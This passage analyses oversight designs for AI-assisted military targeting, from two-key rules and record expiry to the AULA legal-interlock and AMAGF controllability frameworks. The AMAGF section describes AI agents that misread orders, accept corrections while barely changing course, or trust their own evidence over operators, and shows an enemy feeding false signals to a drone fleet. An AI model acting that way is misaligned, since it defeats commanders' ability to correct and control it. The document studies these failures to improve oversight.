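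*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes Australian defence policy settings that require an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each function that uses AI and a record of every delegation. Investigators would know whom to ask, but naming an officer does not give that officer access to anything.

A full set of clearances only permits the commander to look, so somebody also has to search the compartments for facts about each target and bring them to the commander. Without that search, the commander will be blamed for not watching footage they were entitled to see but had never heard of, much like the operators in Elish's crumple zones.

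The design also entrusts many secrets to one person, which makes the authoriser a valuable target for foreign spies. It also brings the authoriser closer to being a dictator in the sense used in the responsibility theorems. When one person decides alone, it is clear who is responsible, but nobody can block that person's mistake or crime.

### Two keys

Under the American two-person rule, nobody may work alone on a nuclear weapon or its launch controls, and each person must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. Before a missile crew turn their two keys, they check that the launch order is authentic by comparing its codes with codes locked in a safe.

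It does not show that the order is justified, and the President can give it without anyone's agreement. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force held that he did not need to know and discharged him. The rule gives more than one person the power to stop a launch but deliberately limits what the crew know about the reasons for it.

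Two keys work well against one disloyal or unstable officer, but much less well against an error in information that both officers rely on. If a second commander had to approve the strike on the building beside the barracks, that commander's screen would also show a storehouse. Even the nuclear force has had failures of this kind. In August 2007, airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them to Louisiana. Several teams that should have checked the missiles assumed the warheads were dummies and skipped the checks or did them poorly, and nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours.

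When two people must both agree to a launch, either can prevent one that should happen. Nuclear planners accept this risk because an unauthorised launch would be much worse than a late one. A ship's crew with seconds to shoot down an incoming missile would reasonably choose differently.

### Commanders and commissars

China also pairs officers, but it does so to keep the military under Communist Party control. The People's Liberation Army belongs to the Party, and its larger units have a military commander and a political commissar of equal standing. The unit's Party committee makes important decisions collectively, and the commissar usually serves as its secretary. In an emergency, the commander may act first and answer to the committee afterwards.

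Judged by the three tests, a commissar has more authority than any Western legal adviser, because commissar and commander lead the unit together. A commissar who attends the same briefings also knows much of what the commander knows. But the Party created the post to keep the army loyal, so a commissar's main task is to make the unit respond to the Party's reasons, while the tracking condition concerns moral ones. If both officers believe the record, the commissar has no special reason to doubt that the building is a storehouse.

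The arrangement slows decisions and can make it unclear who is in command. It also depends on the officers who check others' loyalty being loyal themselves. In October 2025, the Party expelled Admiral Miao Hua, who had run the military's political work department, for serious violations of discipline and suspected crimes. Targeting software would add another difficulty, because a commissar who can vouch for the commander still cannot vouch for a target list without being able to tell why the program ranked one target above another.

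### Separate evidence for separate reviewers

Pairing officers does little about shared error unless they learn different things. Take the earlier list of 1,000 targets with 20 wrong entries, where each reviewer misses one wrong entry in ten and half of those misses are shared. Four reviewers let about 1 wrong strike through. With a fifth, the number is:

20 × (0.5 × 0.1 + (0.5 × 0.1)⁵) ≈ 1

The fifth reviewer changes almost nothing. Suppose the force keeps four reviewers and gives them separate evidence instead, so that β, the shared part of their misses, falls from 0.5 to 0.1:

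20 × (0.1 × 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1)⁴) ≈ 0.2

That is one wrong strike for every five such lists, down from one per list. Even a fairly poor second source can help. One careful reviewer, plus a checker who misses four in ten wrong entries but errs independently, would let through 20 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.8 wrong entries, fewer than the four reviewers who share half their misses would.

An imagery analyst could describe a building before seeing its label in the database, while a specialist in civilian harm checks maps and local websites. The order matters because the label could influence the analyst's description. In 2004, three FBI examiners matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, and an expert appointed by the court agreed. Spanish police then identified the print as another man's. The later FBI examiners knew the first one's conclusion, and the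 US Justice Department's inspector general found that this weakened their check.

Separate evidence mainly restores knowledge. It requires extra collection and staff, and it is hardest to arrange where secrecy is tightest. Two reports may look independent but come from the same agent, and only someone cleared for both can find that out. The force may also have only one source on a site, and then no arrangement of reviewers will lower β much.

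### Target records that expire

The 2015 American rules on estimating civilian harm required recent imagery, but they allowed the judgement about a building's function to be as old as the database. A force could also set an expiry date for that judgement in each database entry, after which nobody could approve a strike on the site until an analyst had confirmed its use with new evidence.

This design is stronger than warnings like those that senior officers reportedly set aside before the Minab strike, because an expired record would have blocked approval by default until somebody rechecked it. Sharing a report's date across compartments can also be safer than sharing its source. The target officer in the running example could learn that the secret report behind the entry was nine years old without learning who wrote it.

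The work is manageable in peacetime. In an invented example, a command that kept 50,000 fixed sites on file, rechecked each every two years and spent half an hour on each check would need 12,500 hours a year, or about seven full-time analysts. Some sites would take days, but the command could recheck a building next to a barracks more often than a radar on an empty hill.

Expiry dates keep target entries up to date only if analysts check each target again before renewing its entry. An analyst who just rereads the entry will renew any mistake in it, as may have happened at Minab. Commanders will also want to waive the expiry rule on the first day of a war, when genuine targets have expired along with false ones. A recently checked entry can still be wrong, because a building's use can change the week after someone checks it.

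### A limit on approvals per hour

Aviation rules limit how long pilots may fly, however fit they feel. A similar rule could set a minimum time for each approval, or a maximum number per hour, and so protect a reviewer's capacity. If a force requires 30 minutes of review for each of 1,000 targets, the total is:

1,000 × 0.5 hours = 500 person-hours

With one review per target, twenty reviewers could do this in 25 hours of work each. If four people each spent half an hour on every target, the same 20 staff would need 100 hours each. Two reviewers per target would take 50 hours, and if they shared only a tenth of their misses, they would let about 0.36 wrong strikes through, fewer than four reviewers would if they shared half of theirs. A force short of time therefore gains more by giving reviewers separate evidence than by adding approvals.

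A lone authoriser would need all 500 hours, or 50 ten-hour days. A commander with less time must delegate, shorten the list or examine only part of it. Checking a random sample would at least indicate how accurate the list is. If 20 of the 1,000 entries are wrong, a sample of 50 takes 25 hours to check and has roughly a 64% chance of containing at least one of them. If the check is good enough to recognise a wrong entry, the commander could then send the whole list back.

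Staff can defeat the purpose of such a limit without breaking it, by leaving a folder open for 30 minutes while doing something else or by listing a compound of 40 buildings as one target. The limit also delays attacks on moving targets, so it would need a faster route for them and a record of how often staff used that route. Task Force 9's reported claims of self-defence show how an exception can become the usual route.

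### A protected right to halt

More time is wasted if the person who finds a problem cannot stop anything. On American military firing ranges, anyone who sees a danger can call a ceasefire, whatever their rank. A similar rule for strike chains could let any participant, and outsiders such as the staff of a surveillance programme, place a hold on a target. The hold would last for a set time, and only a senior officer who had investigated the reason could lift it. Commanders could not punish a hold made in good faith.

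The power to call a halt gives authority to people who have relevant knowledge but otherwise couldn't act on it. The analyst who noticed changes at the Minab school in 2019 could have put a hold on the entry instead of leaving a note in a separate system. This power also eases the legal position of a subordinate who has doubts, because calling a halt, unlike refusing an order, only requires saying that something needs checking.

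Holds will also delay proper attacks. If each of four people wrongly stops 1% of the 980 correct entries, about 39 genuine targets will wait. An hour's wait usually does little harm when the target is a warehouse, but it could get people killed when the target is a rocket launcher preparing to fire. A disloyal or over-cautious officer could also stop one target after another.

The right to call a halt does not help if the person who holds it has no reason to use it. None of the four people reviewing the storehouse would have called a halt, and the staff who filmed the civilians would have called one only if somebody had given them the list of addresses. A written protection may also fail to persuade people that they can safely call a halt when they have just seen senior lawyers lose their jobs.

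### Limits agreed before the operation

When a decision will come too fast for anyone to stop it, people can make part of it in advance. The philosopher Kate Devitt proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents patients use to state what treatment they would want if they became unable to choose. Commanders and their advisers would deliberate while they had time, and write down what an autonomous system may do, where, for how long and when it must stop.

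The directive moves the test of capacity to a calmer moment and makes a general intention specific enough to argue about. A lawyer can ask why the permitted area includes a market, and an engineer can say that the system confuses buses with army lorries. A directive could require someone to have confirmed a building's use within the past 90 days, which would have delayed the strike on the supposed storehouse.

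The medical comparison is limited because advance consent can justify risks that patients accept to their own bodies, but not risks that commanders set for other people. A directive may also rest on false information, and nobody can foresee every situation. Petrov, for example, doubted his alarm because of something he noticed that night. If the operation is secret, the directive will be too, and the people who could have found the gap in it may never read it.

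### Records that inspectors can follow

One investigator of the Baghuz attack said he saw conflicting copies of a report and never found some of the footage. Cryptography can make conflicting or missing records easier to detect.

A program computes a digest for each document, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one letter. Each log entry includes the digest of the one before it, so anyone who rewrites an old entry would also have to rewrite every later one. If several offices hold copies of the digests, no single office can rewrite the log unnoticed.

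The documents can stay in their compartments, and only their digests go into a shared log. A random number is mixed into each digest so that outsiders cannot test guesses, such as "storehouse", against it. An inspector cleared for several compartments starts from the strike, follows the log from one office to the next and checks that each original still matches its digest. If an original is missing, its digest shows that it once existed.

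Such a log does not give the authoriser any knowledge, time or power before the strike. It may make people more careful, and it can help prevent the next mistake if someone acts on what the inspectors find. Its entries show only that nobody has changed a document since logging it, not that the document is true or that people logged every conversation. Even the timing of entries could reveal that a secret programme had become busy. The inspectors also need access that a defence secretary cannot withdraw to stop the inquiry.

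### AULA

Blycha and colleagues combine several of these designs in their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which they propose for companies and civilian agencies as well as armed forces. It works in stages:

1. An organisation enters each AI system in an independent register and links it to a legal person, such as a defence department. The system's file names the Accountable Officer.
2. Lawyers and planners write the rules of engagement and the mission plan as ordinary text paired with machine-readable conditions.
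3. Before the system acts, a separate component called a legal interlock tests the act against those conditions. It allows the act, denies it or refers it to a named officer.
4. The interlock logs the result, the version of the rules and a digest of the information it used.

For chosen kinds of attack, several officers' interlocks must each allow the use of force. Different administrators run the interlocks, so one compromised component cannot authorise force alone. Officers can delegate authority to other systems, but each delegation can only narrow that authority. A drone also carries its limits on board. In a fictional exercise in the paper, a search-and-rescue drone loses contact in the mountains, and an onboard chip checks every manoeuvre against the plan until the link returns or the mission's authority expires.

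AULA would help most with authority and later investigation. An inquiry could establish who allowed the strike, under which orders and on what data. The interlock also rejects information whose origin or digest fails a check, but the storehouse entry would pass because a real analyst wrote it and nobody has tampered with it. Using four interlocks instead of one would not help if all four checked the same entry.

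Blycha and colleagues also accept that the design records an approval given without evaluation but does not prevent it. They leave the commander and the legal officer to judge who is a civilian and how much harm is excessive. Full encryption of the parties' exchanges weakens the checking too, because the monitoring system can then read only signatures and digests, and cannot detect a pattern that appears only in the content. In a compartmented chain, it could therefore miss the connection between a target list and a film of the street.

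The paper calls its statements about preventing failures "design claims" that still need a formal specification and a model of possible attacks. It leaves simulation results and the application to lethal autonomous weapons to later papers.

### AMAGF

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, is concerned with AI agents that interpret orders, make plans and use tools. The paper's Agentic Military AI Governance Framework (AMAGF) is built around six ways of losing control over them:

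- the agent understands an order differently from the person who gave it
- it accepts a correction but hardly changes what it does
- it trusts its own evidence over the operator's judgement
- its small steps add up to something irreversible
- the operator's picture of what it is doing goes out of date
- agents in a group react to one another until nobody can direct them

AMAGF measures each of six problems on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest of the six values is the Control Quality Score, so good results on five problems cannot offset a bad result on the other. As the score falls, software outside the agent restricts what the agent can do on its own.

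| Score | What the agents may do |
|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Continue the mission with routine monitoring |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Continue with more checkpoints and test commands |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Take only reversible actions |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Protect themselves, with explicit permission for each action |
| Below 0.2 | Follow a preset safe routine |

The paper illustrates this with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds them false signs of a valuable target, three drones treat the signs as real, and the score drops from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells them to ignore the target. One drone acknowledges the order but makes only 40% of the change, the score falls to 0.58, and all eight lose permission to do anything irreversible. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs, and the mission is back to normal after 45 minutes.

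The score depends heavily on calibration. At that low point, Sahoo divides the drone's 40% by a target of 60% and enters 0.67 for its response to correction. Elsewhere in the scenario, Sahoo enters the raw ratio. Doing the same here would have given the drone 0.4 and put the fleet on the edge of the next, much stricter level. Sahoo lists calibration among the framework's limitations, along with the load on operators and the danger that an enemy could deliberately lower the score to paralyse the force. One suggested defence is to keep the thresholds secret, which could add them to the information withheld from reviewers.

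AMAGF's budget for irreversible acts resembles a limit on approvals. Each tool the agent uses counts for between 0 and 1 against the budget, and authorising the release of a weapon counts for 1. When the agent reaches the budget, it must stop and get fresh permission. With a budget of 5, it would stop after every five releases. But the commander sets the budget, and a commander who set it at 1,000 could work through the first day's target list in Iran without the agent stopping for permission.

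The framework would help a commander notice that software had stopped following orders. In the running example, however, the software interprets and carries out the order correctly, accepts every correction and classifies the building as a storehouse, as the commander does. The measure for differences of belief compares the agent with its operator, so it gives a perfect score when both are wrong in the same way. The Control Quality Score could therefore be close to 1 when the missile hits a building that both have misidentified.

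As of early December 2026, neither AULA nor AMAGF had a published trial in real operations. Both papers are useful as lists of what a force would have to build and measure.

### When delay counts as a risk

Nearly all these designs take time, but the Pentagon's recent orders favor speed. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 28 September memorandum directing approving officials to treat delay as an operational risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version dated 5 November instructs senior officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

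The memorandum is about getting counter-drone equipment into use. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, which carried the Pentagon's announcement, gives the main rules. Every hurdle must have an owner, a timetable and a way to refer it to a higher official. If an approving official has not acted within 30 days, the applicant tells the Secretary's office. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews of weapons within 10 days of getting the information they need. The rules for using this equipment in operations do not change.

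This is more reasonable than the slogan about delay suggests. Unknown drones have been flying over American bases, and a jammer can't protect them during the months it takes to get a radio frequency. Giving each hurdle an owner also makes clear who is responsible for it. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment.

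However, an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force in charge of speeding up counter-drone work. The published accounts mention no matching duty for an official who approves a request too quickly. An official who is unsure will therefore find approval easier, which is the opposite of what a protected right to halt is meant to achieve.

The memorandum also requires services to reuse one another's approvals and test results, and forbids a second safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. This avoids duplicated work but raises β, because every service that relies on the first review also misses any fault that review missed. A force could check for such faults and still avoid most of the duplicated work by having a second team examine a random sample of approvals with its own tests.

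No published order applies this approach to approving strikes. If the Pentagon extended it to strike approvals, its records would list the 500 person-hours spent checking 1,000 targets as a risk, but might omit the wrong entries found during those checks.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, Hegseth announced a more ambitious plan for speed, an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer that would spread drones and robots across the armed forces. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* makes the official case for haste, saying that adversaries together produce millions of unmanned systems a year while the United States has been slow to field them in large numbers.

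An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November set targets of 7 January for sending the President a nominee to lead the new Autonomous Warfare Command and 1 October 2027 for the command's first operating capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise a new combatant command of this kind. A Senate committee has proposed one, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support in the defence bill as shaky. The start-up money was to come from another bill, whose passage was also in doubt (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*).

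A single headquarters for autonomous warfare could remedy divided responsibility, depending on what it would be responsible for. The command's approved mission is to unite the armed forces and industry to build and sustain unmanned systems quickly and cheaply, and to "deliver persistent combat power". Most of that is procurement. Hegseth also wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* describes as control over people, money and buying. But MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that he wants to combine procurement with operations, and a combatant command normally directs forces.

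US Special Operations Command is the obvious precedent. It has its own budget and buys its own equipment, but by law the regional commander commands special operations in the region unless the President or the Secretary of Defense decides otherwise. If Congress copied this arrangement, the new command alone would choose, test and supply a drone, but Central Command would still approve its targets in the Middle East.

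A single command could still improve control. It could keep every test result and accident report for a system, give them to the officers who use it and withdraw a faulty version everywhere at once. An engineer who knows that a model confuses workshops with storehouses would know which office to tell. But the command's leaders will be judged on how fast they field systems, so a separate body should decide whether the tests were good enough.

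If the command also ran the attacks, the same officer would be responsible for the drone and its use, which would combine knowledge of the equipment with authority over the strike. It would also let the command review its own products and operations, as the planners of the Iran hostage rescue reviewed their own plan. Under either arrangement, an intelligence agency outside the command would probably still supply the entry that identifies a building as a storehouse.

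Congress could set the boundary in the law that creates the command, by stating who approves attacks and who must receive the test results. But there may be no such law. In that case, according to the November memo, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", which would leave him to set much of the boundary himself.
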